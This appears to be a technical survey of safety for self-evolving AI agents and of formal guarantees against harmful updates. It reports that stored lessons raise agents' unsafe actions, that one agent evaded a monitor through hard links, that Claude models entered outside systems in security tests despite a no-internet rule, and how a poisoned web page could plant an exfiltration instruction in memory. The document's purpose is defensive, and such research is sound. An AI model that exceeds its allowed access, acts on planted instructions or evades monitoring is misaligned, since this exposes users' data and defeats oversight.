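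In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether lessons from harmless work make an agent more willing to do harmful work. Their agents completed ordinary tasks on websites, saved what they had learned, and retrieved three of these lessons at each step of later tasks. The researchers then gave the agents 100 harmful browser tasks. As a control, they replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of about the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks on which each agent behaved unsafely.

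| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

In the control, longer prompts alone had little effect, so the content of the lessons caused most of the increase. A change of five tasks for one model could be chance, but a related experiment with a fixed set of lessons found an increase in all 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ today.

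Some of the increase reflects greater competence. On a benchmark of household tasks, the group examined cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Depending on the model, in 18% to 39% of these cases the lesson had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously bungled. In most of the other cases, the agent applied lessons about how to get things done where it should have refused. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

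Shao and colleagues let a coding agent save strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of those requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

### What engineers can still enumerate

Nobody can list everything an agent might write into its memory. But the software around the language model has simpler state, such as which tools the agent may use, whether the network is open, and whether the agent has read a private file. Engineers can model this state and assume that the language model may take any permitted action at any time. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the language model as an adversary limited only by the interface through which it calls tools.

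This over-approximates the real model, so a proof holds for any weights, context or memory, just as a verified fallback controller protects a machine whatever the advanced controller commands. It also avoids the halting problem. Whether an agent will ever open the network may be undecidable, but checking whether the rules permit it to do so after reading a private file requires examining only a few states.

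A tool could obtain more precise results by using the language model's actual choices. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that combines these choices with a model of the environment and verifies the result with the model checker Storm. The method works only if each choice depends on the current state alone, so it does not cover agents that also consult their memory.

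### A private file, a network and a notebook

Suppose an agent may read private files and use the internet, but must never send private information out. Its software follows three rules:

- Reading private files sets a "read" flag, closes the network and saves notes in the agent's memory.
- The network may open only if the flag is clear.
- Ending a session clears the flag and closes the network.

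The agent starts with the flag clear, the network closed and the memory empty. An engineer first builds a model with only the flag and the network, which have four combinations. From the starting state, the agent can read a file, which sets the flag, or open the network. From either of the resulting states, every permitted action leads to one of the three states already found. The fourth combination, with the flag set and the network open, is therefore unreachable, however many sessions the agent runs.

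The proof is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the private information stays private. The flag records only whether the agent has read a private file in the current session, while the agent's notes remain in memory after the session ends. The memory is outside the property's cone of influence, so a tool could delete it from the model without changing the result.

Adding the memory as a third bit gives eight nominal combinations. The last column of the table shows the effect of also requiring the memory to be empty before the network may open.

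| Flag | Network | Memory | Original rules | With the extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Closed | Empty | Reachable (start) | Reachable (start) |
| Clear | Open | Empty | Reachable | Reachable |
| Set | Closed | Private notes | Reachable | Reachable |
| Clear | Closed | Private notes | Reachable | Reachable |
| Clear | Open | Private notes | **Reachable, unsafe** | Unreachable |
| Set | Closed | Empty | Unreachable | Unreachable |
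| Set | Open | Empty | Unreachable | Unreachable |
| Set | Open | Private notes | Unreachable | Unreachable |

Under the original rules, the agent can reach five of the eight combinations, and it can reach the unsafe one in only three actions. It reads a private file, ends the session and opens the network. It can then send its notes to any website.

With the extra condition, four combinations are reachable and all are safe. An engineer can also prove safety without a search, because "if the network is open, the flag is clear and the memory is empty" is an inductive invariant. Reading a file and ending a session both close the network, so they can't break the invariant. Opening the network can't break it either, because that requires a clear flag and an empty memory.

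After the repair, an agent that has read one private file can never use the network again, because no rule empties its memory. A designer might therefore let the agent erase its notes whenever the flag is clear. In the three-bit model, erasing the notes returns the agent to its starting state and adds no new states. But in a new session, the real agent could load the notes into its context, erase them from memory and open the network while the context still contained the private information. The model does not cover this case because it has no bit for the context. The designer could prevent the leak by making the agent set the flag whenever it loads its notes.

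Permission systems also need to keep track of the past, because in the example the request to open the network looks the same in the safe case and the unsafe one. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that Cedar, a widely used language for permission rules, is stateless by design, which limits it when permissions depend on the order of actions or on persistent context. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a language whose rules can refer to the order of tool calls and to the tools' current state.

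### Labels that follow the data

Closing the network until the memory is empty is crude, because most notes may be harmless. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, a system from Google DeepMind, attach a label to each file instead. The confidentiality labels are public, internal, sensitive and secret, in that order. The agent's context has a label too. Writing T for the context's label, σ(f) for the label of file f, and max for the stricter of two labels, the basic rules are:

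- reading f: T becomes max(T, σ(f))
- writing f: σ(f) becomes max(σ(f), T)

If the agent reads a sensitive file and then writes notes, the notes become sensitive. If the next session starts with a public context, the agent can use the network freely until it reads the notes. The context then becomes sensitive again, and the policy can stop the agent from sending anything to an outside website. This works only if the system keeps the file labels when a session ends.

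Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back network requests, and records the program's calls to the operating system. It does this because the text of a command may not show what the command does, since a one-line command may start a long program. Tether translates the recorded calls into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats information as having passed between them. The changes become permanent only if the policy allows every action.

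Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants of a policy with 24 rules. One is that secret data never enter the agent's context if none are there at the start. Another is that sensitive data reach only local machines and the application's own services. A language model helped write the proofs, and the theorem prover Lean 4 checked them. The proofs use induction on the sequence of actions, so they cover runs of any length. Searching long runs is much harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found no study that used model checking on realistic tasks that may involve hundreds of actions.

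The group also replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's commands, caught 315 of the attacks and stopped 155 harmless runs.

These figures cover only runs whose actions Tether can model. They leave out background processes and databases, which Tether can block but can't follow in detail. They also leave out attacks recognisable only by judging content, such as a malicious change to a program the agent is allowed to edit. By the group's count, 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other require that kind of judgement. The group also used runs from the benchmarks to refine its policy, so Tether may do worse on new tasks.

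### Keeping untrusted text from gaining authority

Memory can also let harmful content from the internet affect an agent's later decisions. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells the agent to send a customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves a summary of the page in its own words. When a user asks about backups weeks later, the agent retrieves the summary, which looks like its own advice.

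Louck modelled a memory with three slots and up to two sessions. If the agent's permission to act depends on what a note says, or on a record of sources that rewriting can erase, the model checker finds a short attack in which the agent saves untrusted text, paraphrases it and then acts on it. The proposed defence bases permission on where the information originally came from. A summary of an untrusted page stays untrusted, and the agent may base an important action on it only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that particular action. With this rule, all 3,270 reachable states are safe.

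The model checker also confirmed that every step preserves an inductive invariant in a memory of this size. The extension to any number of slots and sessions relies on a handwritten argument. In tests on eight language models, rewritten attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences and never against Louck's.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, proved a related guarantee for unlimited sequences of memory operations. The agent sees only a reference to each untrusted item in its memory until a user or a verifying model has read the exact text and approved it. The main theorem is that every value reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved for that tool beforehand. They checked the proof in Lean 4 for a single user's memory and any strategy the agent might follow. No attack succeeded on a benchmark of poisoned memories, even when the agent itself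 did the approving.

An approval in PerMIT covers a value and a tool, but not a purpose or a time. A user who approves an email address for one message therefore approves it for later messages with different contents. The theorem assumes every approval is correct, so a careless approval can let an attack through without violating the theorem.

### When the model of the software is wrong

A proof about abstract actions protects a computer only if the software identifies those actions correctly. Sistla and colleagues had another AI agent try to get around Tether. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third. The early version had missed, for example, hard links, which give one file a second name. The theorems, which assume that real commands are translated correctly into abstract actions, hadn't changed between versions. The faults were in that translation.

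Engineers can look for such mismatches by testing the model and the software together. *AgentRFC* (2026) uses a real implementation to replay each violation that a model checker finds in a communication protocol for agents. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) checks an agent's tool permissions across 273 reachable states and includes deliberately broken versions to confirm that the checker catches them. Neither technique would reveal a hard link that the model doesn't include.

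Assumptions about the environment can fail too. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during four security tests whose instructions ruled out internet access, because a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The repaired three-bit system would fail in the same way if its software recorded the network as closed while the connection was open. All four reachable states would still be safe in the formal model, but the agent could send out its private notes.

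## Bounding the weights that further training can reach

The agents described above changed their notes but kept their weights. Online fine-tuning changes the weights, so the state to verify is the complete list of weights, and each batch of training data is an input. These states are too numerous to enumerate, because even a small network has hundreds of weights and each can take a practically continuous range of values. But the same starting weights, data and settings always lead to the same final weights, so one can ask which final weights training could have produced if some of the data had been different.

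*Abstract Gradient Training* (AGT; Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a reachability problem. The method tracks a set of possible weight vectors through training instead of a single one.

### Applying a training step to a set

Training tries to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's answers are. For each example, the computer calculates a gradient, which tells it how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose. It averages the gradients over a batch B of examples and moves the weights θ in the opposite direction:

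θ′ = θ − α · (average gradient at θ over B)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. AGT fixes the starting weights, the order of the examples, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps. It then allows one of three kinds of change to the data:

- **Bounded changes:** up to n examples may differ from the originals, each by a limited amount in its input, its label or both.
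- **Removal:** up to n examples may be missing.
- **Replacement:** up to n examples may give way to anything at all.

The set Θ₀ contains only the starting weights. Each later set contains every result of taking one step from a member of the previous set:

Θₜ = {θ − α · (average gradient at θ over B̃) : θ ∈ Θₜ₋₁ and B̃ is a permitted version of batch t}

Unlike a model checker, AGT needs only the weights after the final step, and it always finishes because the number of steps is known in advance.

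The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so AGT replaces each one with an over-approximation. The central theorem justifies this. Let M(D) be the weights that training on dataset D produces, and let J be any quantity that should stay small, such as the error on a test set. If Θ contains M(D) for every permitted dataset D, then

max J(M(D)) over permitted datasets D ≤ max J(θ) over θ in Θ.

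The theorem holds because the worst permitted dataset leads to some weight vector in Θ, so the maximum over Θ is at least as bad. It is useful because it replaces the search over datasets on the left side with a search over one simple shape on the right. Even if training uses only 128 labels, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ ways to flip ten of them.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. To push a box through a training step, AGT uses interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the calculation with a range that is sure to contain it. For subtraction, the rule is

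[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

To multiply two ranges, the computer takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their end points. If a weight lies between −1 and 2 and the signal it multiplies lies between 1 and 3, the product lies between −3 and 6. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, which leaves a range from 0 to 6.

One step of AGT with intervals works as follows:

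1. Pass each example through the network, with ranges for the weights and for any input that may have changed.
2. Work backwards from the loss to get a range for the gradient of every weight.
3. Combine these ranges over the batch into a lower limit g_L and an upper limit g_U for each average gradient.
4. Update each weight's range [θ_L, θ_U] to [θ_L − α·g_U, θ_U − α·g_L].

The third step depends on the permitted change. If examples can be removed, the average gradient for a weight is highest when the n examples with the smallest gradients for that weight are missing. AGT chooses the missing examples separately for each weight, although in a real dataset the same examples would be missing for every weight. Suppose a batch has two examples, whose gradients for two weights are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and one example may be missing. The true average is (1.5, 1.5), (3, 0) or (0, 3), but the box must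 also include (3, 3).

When examples can be replaced, a sufficiently strange replacement could have an enormous gradient, so the developer has to clip every entry of each example's gradient to between -κ and κ, in the real training run as well as in the analysis. If κ is 0.5, ten replaced examples can add at most 5 to each entry of the summed gradient. This adds at most 0.05 to the average in a batch of 100 but only 0.0005 in a batch of 10,000, which is one reason large batches give tighter bounds.

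Interval arithmetic takes about four times as much work as the ordinary calculation, but Sosnin and colleagues found that in practice it usually added less than twice the normal training time.

### A model with one weight

The weakness of intervals already appears in a model with a single weight θ and the loss (θ − y)², where y is the value that the model should learn. The gradient is 2(θ − y). With a learning rate of 0.1, each step gives

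θ′ = θ − 0.2(θ − y).

Training starts at θ = 0, and at every step y may be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. To find the exact range, collect the two occurrences of θ:

θ′ = 0.8θ + 0.2y

If the possible values of θ span a width w, the next ones span 0.8w from the old weight and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from y:

w′ = 0.8w + 0.04

The width approaches 0.2 and never exceeds it, because each step pulls the weight towards the data and so shrinks earlier differences.

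Interval arithmetic applied to the original formula doesn't notice that both occurrences of θ are the same number. To find the highest possible result, it takes the first θ at its upper limit and the second at its lower limit. The range of the gradient term, 0.2w + 0.04, is then added to the old width:

w′ = 1.2w + 0.04

The pull towards the data has become a push outwards. Starting from zero, the two recurrences give 0.2(1 − 0.8ᵗ) and 0.2(1.2ᵗ − 1) after t steps.

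| Steps | Exact width | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.298 |
| 10 | 0.179 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.198 | 7.47 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 1,820 |

After 20 steps, the true weight is between 0.89 and 1.09, while the interval runs from about −2.75 to 4.72. If the quantity J in the theorem is the weight's squared distance from 1, its true maximum is 0.012, but the interval only proves that it is at most 14. J is 1 at the untrained weight of 0, so the interval proof can't rule out that training made the model worse.

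Smaller steps don't help. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 200 steps, the exact width is still just under 0.2, but the interval width rises to 10.3.

In this example, rewriting the formula before applying intervals avoids the problem. But a neural network's gradient depends on its weights in a much more complicated way, and no such rewriting removes all the repeated terms.

### Shapes that remember dependencies

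A polytope can represent relationships between weights that a box can't, such as one weight being high only when another is low. It is a region with flat sides, described by inequalities such as θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ 1. Finding its limits requires solving optimisation problems at each step. Mixed-integer domains are even more precise. They add yes/no variables, which can indicate whether someone changed a particular example or whether a unit in the network is active, and they can include products of unknown quantities. But the resulting optimisation problems are NP-hard, so solving them can take a very long time.

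Sosnin and colleagues compared these options on a classifier with ten weights. It learned from 128 points in 14 steps, and one label could be wrong. The table gives the widths of the final ranges, summed over all the weights.

| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
| Linear inequalities, all steps together | 207.7 | 157 s |
| Mixed-integer with products, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 s |
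| Mixed-integer with products, all steps together | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

The last method gives exact ranges, meaning that for each weight, some label flip reaches each end. These ranges are 22 times narrower than the intervals and took almost 1,500 times as long to compute. Most of the improvement comes from analysing all 14 steps together. If the solver treats each step precisely but passes only a box to the next one, it loses the information about which weight values can occur together, and the ranges are not much narrower than with linear inequalities.

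With only one wrong label, there are 128 alternative datasets, and the group checked its answer by training on every one of them. Retraining is a good verification method for a problem this small, but not when several labels may be wrong or when inputs can vary continuously.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the training run and the final test into one optimisation problem, without enclosing the trained weights in a box in between. Every solution the solver finds is a real harmful dataset, and the solver also keeps an upper bound on how harmful any dataset could be. The answer is exact when the harm from the worst dataset found equals that bound. If time runs out first, the bound is still valid. The models had a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points, the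 solver reached an exact answer within an hour only for up to five flipped labels. Earlier methods, including AGT with intervals, could not guarantee a single correct test answer in these experiments.

### Results on larger models

For larger models, the group used intervals. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the model is guaranteed to get right whichever permitted dataset it was trained on.

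| Task | Weights that training could change | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | A network with one hidden layer of 50 units | Limited changes to up to 10,000 records in each batch |
| Handwritten digits | One linear layer with 32 inputs | Flipped labels |
| Retinal scans | The final dense layer of a small image network | Altered images, flipped labels or both |
| Steering angles from road images | Dense layers with 100, 50 and 10 units | Small shifts in the recorded angle |

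The electricity test had about two million records in batches of 10,000, so the changes could affect every record. The bound on the model's error was still somewhat informative after one pass through the data. Wider and deeper networks gave weaker guarantees, and a higher learning rate made the bounds worsen faster.

AGT took a few seconds on the digits. The strongest competing method trains 3,000 separate models on different parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so one bad example can affect only one vote. It took about 20 hours but gave better guarantees than AGT in every case. AGT beat another method, randomised smoothing, only when few labels were wrong. AGT's training run had three steps, each using all 60,000 images in one batch.

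The retinal test comes closest to a planned update. The group first trained a model without one type of abnormality, then fine-tuned it on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed the new type. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the new scans, the certified accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. Beyond that, the proof no longer guaranteed an improvement. The guarantee weakened sooner if the images could change too.

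In the steering test, fine-tuning on a video with difficult lighting improved the model's predictions, but the certified error grew with the number of doubtful labels and was very sensitive to how far each label could shift.

### Language models with a small trainable part

AGT's language-model test used 40,000 film reviews. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, turned each review into 768 numbers, and a small network with one layer of 100 units learned to tell from these whether the review was positive. Training could change only the small network's weights, about 77,000 in total, while GPT-2's stayed fixed. Each batch held the whole dataset and training made three passes, so this run too had only three steps.

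*Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) first reported this result, as a way to protect privacy. A company can add random noise to a model's answers so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's review was in the training data. The usual method adds enough noise to hide the effect of one review even if it could reverse any answer. AGT can often prove that an answer would stay the same even if, say, 30 reviews were different, and such an answer needs much less noise. The model kept nearly its full accuracy at privacy settings up to ten times as strict as those the usual method could manage.

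*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) applied AGT to newer language models. They placed a classifier for hateful messages on top of Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B or Llama-3.2-1B, again without changing the language model. The classifier had one hidden layer of 16 units and learned from 500 messages, mostly in 100 steps. AGT was used to prove that replacing one training message can hardly change the loss on any other message. A classifier with this property can't have relied much on memorising individual messages, so it should do almost as well on new messages as on those it learned from. The resulting bounds were much tighter than those from earlier methods with equally firm guarantees, but in tests on images they loosened as the number of layers increased.

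None of these experiments bounds the weights of a language model that writes text, and such a bound would be only part of a guarantee about a chatbot. Each certificate for a classifier covers a single input, showing for example that a particular review is still classified as positive with every weight vector in the box. A guarantee about a chatbot would have to cover every context as well as every weight vector, and exact verification is already very hard for a transformer with fixed weights.

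A kind of proof that takes less computation exists for GPT-2's weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that show, without revealing the weights, that a finished update stayed within a declared size or form. One proof of 1.7 megabytes covers 73 blocks of weights, and a computer can check it in about 10 milliseconds. The proof applies to one update that has already happened, and it bounds how far the weights moved but doesn't establish what the model now does.

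### Planned updates and learning from users

AGT's assumptions suit a company that retrains a product on a schedule. Suppose the maker of the melanoma program has 10,000 new photographs and suspects that up to 50 have the wrong label. It chooses and can record the starting weights, the order and the settings. It can then calculate the box for 50 wrong labels and test whether every weight vector in it still detects 95% of the melanomas in the test set. The calculation requires the photographs, so the company can't do it when a regulator approves the change plan, but it could make the test part of the plan's acceptance criteria.

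The guarantee depends on the number 50 being right. AGT allows n changes in each batch separately, so the guarantee covers 50 wrong labels even if they all land in the same batch, but it doesn't cover 51.

A system that learns continuously from its users fits the assumptions badly, because the users' activity determines the order of the examples, and order affects the result. In the one-weight model, learning from y = 0 and then y = 1 gives a weight of 0.2, while the reverse order gives 0.16. A proof that assumes the first order and unchanged data would cover only 0.2. Sosnin and colleagues note that one can relax the assumption of a fixed order, but doing so requires more computation and gives looser bounds.

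There is also no original dataset from which to count changes, because a user's message isn't an altered version of some correct message. Nobody can say in advance how many messages will be malicious. The company could allow examples to contain anything and rely on clipping, which limits how far each step can move a weight to α·κ. With a learning rate of 0.05 and clipping at 0.1, the settings in most of Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's experiments, no weight can move by more than 0.5 in 100 steps, whatever the data. They use this extreme case to get a first, crude bound. After 10,000 steps the limit is 50, which is too wide to be useful for most networks, and a system that never stops learning has no final step at which to calculate it.

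A guarantee for unlimited learning needs an inductive invariant, and the one-weight model has one. If θ is between 0 and 1.1 and y is between 0.9 and 1.1, then 0.8θ + 0.2y is between 0.18 and 1.1. The weight therefore stays between 0 and 1.1 forever, whatever order the examples arrive in. Interval arithmetic on the original formula would not establish this bound, because it widens the range to between −0.04 and 1.32 after a single step.

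The invariant exists because this loss always pulls the weight back towards the data. A neural network's loss does not guarantee such an invariant in general, but developers can impose a limit by projecting the weights, after each update, back into a region they have certified.

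## Confining weight updates to a region certified as safe

Abstract Gradient Training starts with the data and calculates which weights could result. A developer can instead start by finding a region of weights in which every model meets a requirement, then force each update to stay inside it. The guarantee holds regardless of the content or order of the training data, so it can cover a system that learns from its users.

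### A region in which every model passes

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain. Let θ be the current weights, and let φ score how badly a model handles an input x whose correct answer is y. A connected region T that contains θ is a locally invariant domain with limit δ if

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

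The average runs over all the cases the original task can produce. In the group's experiments, φ is the error rate, so δ = 0.1 means every model in the region is right at least 90% of the time. The current model must meet the limit, or no such region exists. A region that contains only the current weights also satisfies the definition, but it prevents all learning, so developers want a large region.

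For example, suppose a classifier with two weights answers "yes" if its score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is at least 0. Its weights are (3, 1), and it must keep answering "yes" to the input (1, 2), where its score is 5. If w₁ may move by up to a₁ in either direction and w₂ by up to a₂, the allowed weights form a box, and the lowest possible score in it is 5 − a₁ − 2a₂. The box is therefore safe as long as a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 5. The safe box with the largest area has a₁ = 2.5 and a₂ = 1.25, which lets w₁ range from 0.5 to 5.5 and w₂ from −0.25 to 2.25.

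Suppose training on new data would change the weights to (−3, 1). The score would fall to −1 and the answer would change to "no". To prevent this, the developer projects the new weights onto the box, moving them to the nearest point inside it. For a box, this only requires clipping each weight to its range. The result is (0.5, 1), with a score of 2.5. Projection also alters some harmless updates. The weights (0, 3) would give a score of 6, but they are outside the box, so they are clipped to (0.5, 2.25).

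The weights start inside the box and every update ends by projecting them back into it, so by induction they never leave. An attacker who controls all the training data can make the updates useless but can't make the model violate the requirement. But someone who has a copy of the weights can skip the projection. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the publisher of an open model could use such a region to let others fine-tune it safely. The publisher would then need to run the fine-tuning itself or demand evidence that the fine-tuned weights stayed inside the region, perhaps a cryptographic proof like those in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*.

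### Enlarging the box

For a real network, the group bounds the error with interval bound propagation, this time with fixed test inputs and a range for each weight. The bound is an over-approximation, so the certified box may be smaller than necessary but is always safe for those inputs. The search for a large box maximises

L = size of the box + λ · (δ − bound on the worst error),

where λ is a price, never negative, for exceeding the limit. It proceeds as follows:

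1. Calculate the bound for the current box.
2. Raise λ if the bound exceeds δ, and lower it otherwise.
3. Adjust the ends of every weight's range in the direction that increases L. A high price shrinks the box, and a low one lets it grow.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times, saving the box at regular intervals.
5. Certify each saved box against the real requirement.

The last step is necessary because the search replaces accuracy with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Accuracy jumps whenever an answer flips, so it gives the search no gradient to follow. The search can also end slightly over the limit. Neither problem affects the guarantee, because the final certificate uses the actual accuracy.

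A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one run the group analysed, the box was still growing after 1,000 rounds, but the boxes that allowed the best learning on the next task came early. Later rounds seemed to widen the ranges of weights that hardly mattered and leave the weights that mattered most almost fixed. In the two-weight example, if the next task requires w₁ to fall to −2, an engineer could fix w₂ at 1 and let w₁ range from −2 to 8. This box has no area, but it includes an update that the largest box excludes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore keep several boxes and project the proposed weights onto either the nearest box or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

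### Allowing for a finite test set

The definition concerns all possible cases, but a developer has only N test cases. To guarantee an error rate of at most δ with confidence 1 − β, the bound on the test error must satisfy

bound on test error ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

At 95% confidence, the safety margin is 8.7 percentage points with 200 test cases, 3.9 with 1,000 and 1.2 with 10,000. If the melanoma program must detect 95% of melanomas and the maker has 1,000 melanomas to test it on, the calculation must show that every model in the box detects at least 98.9% of those 1,000.

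The formula assumes that the test cases are independent random draws and did not influence the choice of box. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) explains that choosing what to certify after seeing the test data invalidates the proof, unless a separate bound covers the choice. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for data held out from training, but their printed algorithm uses one dataset both to train the model and to compute the region. A careful developer would draw a fresh set for the final certificate. Certifying ten saved boxes with one test set of 1,000 cases also requires a larger margin, 5.1 points instead of 3.9, for all ten certificates to hold together with 95% confidence.

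### Images, hate speech and eight languages

| Experiment | What later updates could change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, learned in five pairs | A small network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer | Accuracy competitive with methods that give no guarantee |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, learned in five pairs of classes | Only the classifier at the end of ResNet18, an image network | Similar, but telling all the classes apart remained very hard for every method |
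| Hate speech, with one original and five new datasets | One linear layer on top of each of five frozen language models | Useful guarantees for the original dataset, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new one |
| Positive, neutral or negative sentiment in eight languages | One linear layer on top of frozen language models | Accuracy comparable to an ordinary anti-forgetting method for several models |

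When a model learns several tasks in turn, the developer computes a box for each and keeps only the overlap, so the range of allowed weights can only shrink. Storing old examples helps because it lets the developer compute a new box around the current weights. With 15,000 stored examples, the method beat a standard replay method, A-GEM, in the hardest version of the digits test.

Training on two pairs of digits took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for plain training. Searching for the box took 13 of the 27 extra seconds.

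In the hate-speech test, the baseline came from a single language model, M2-BERT. When another model beat that baseline, it may have done so because it represented the text better, so the result doesn't rule out that the projection reduced performance. As in the tests of Abstract Gradient Training, the language models stayed fixed and only supplied the inputs to a small classifier.

### SafeAdapt: confining an agent that learns by trial and error

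In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A fixed test set works less well here because a changed policy leads the agent into different states. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) solves this by covering every state where something could go wrong.

An engineer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. A state is safety-critical if at least one action there is unsafe. The method lists all such states, computes a box of weights in which the policy chooses a safe action in each of them, and then trains the agent on a new task, clipping the weights after every step. The proof makes four assumptions:

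- The states and actions are finite in number.
- Every safety-critical state offers at least one safe action.
- The original policy is already safe by a sufficient margin.
- The agent is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest probability.

The margin lets the search for the box use smoothly varying probabilities. If a state has M safe actions, their total probability must exceed M/(M + 1). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(M + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the greedy choice is safe. With two safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 2/3. Below this threshold, the choice can become unsafe even as the safe total rises. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, the agent picks a safe action. If these change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60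 to 0.61, but the agent picks the unsafe action.

Safety on the original task follows by induction. A safe action never leads directly to an unsafe state, and in the next state the policy again chooses a safe action. The engineer needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are.

The group tested this in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the holes are in different places in the original and new tasks. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, whose positions also change between tasks. The anti-forgetting penalty in the table is elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for the original task. A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty. The values are averages over 10 random seeds.

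| | Ordinary retraining | Anti-forgetting penalty | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: share of critical states handled safely, original task | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake: share of fully safe runs, original task | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake: reward, original task (1.00 before retraining) | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Frozen Lake: reward, new task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple: share of critical states handled safely, original task | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
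| Poisoned Apple: share of fully safe runs, original task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple: reward, original task (1.96 before retraining) | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Poisoned Apple: reward, new task | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, nine out of ten retrained agents fell into a hole because their route passed through the 12% of critical states where they made mistakes. On Poisoned Apple, the first two methods left errors in 7% of the critical states, but all three methods had only safe runs because the agents never visited the states with errors. The runs alone would make all three methods look equally safe, though a different starting position could have exposed the difference.

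SafeAdapt guarantees safety on the original task, but not success. Its reward on the original Poisoned Apple task fell by more than half, and one of its ten Frozen Lake agents avoided every hole without reaching the goal. The guarantee also doesn't cover holes in the new lake or agents that sample their actions. For those agents, with three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold allows the unsafe action a probability of almost a quarter.

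### Whether a safe region leaves room to learn

A region can be safe but contain no model that performs well on the new task. In one test with two pairs of digits, the network had to tell all four digits apart, and with an ordinary box its accuracy on the second pair was only 0.20. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose shaping the box for the next task. They used a small sample of the second pair's images to identify the weights that mattered for it, froze the other 82.5%, and enlarged the box only along the unfrozen weights. Average accuracy rose to 0.73. When they froze 95%, it dropped to 0.07 or less. Without a sample of future data, the best average was 0.39.

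This method therefore works best when the developer knows roughly what changes are coming, as the maker of a medical device does under an FDA change plan. A wrong guess about which weights are important makes the box less useful but not less safe, because the final certificate covers the box regardless of how the developer chose its shape.

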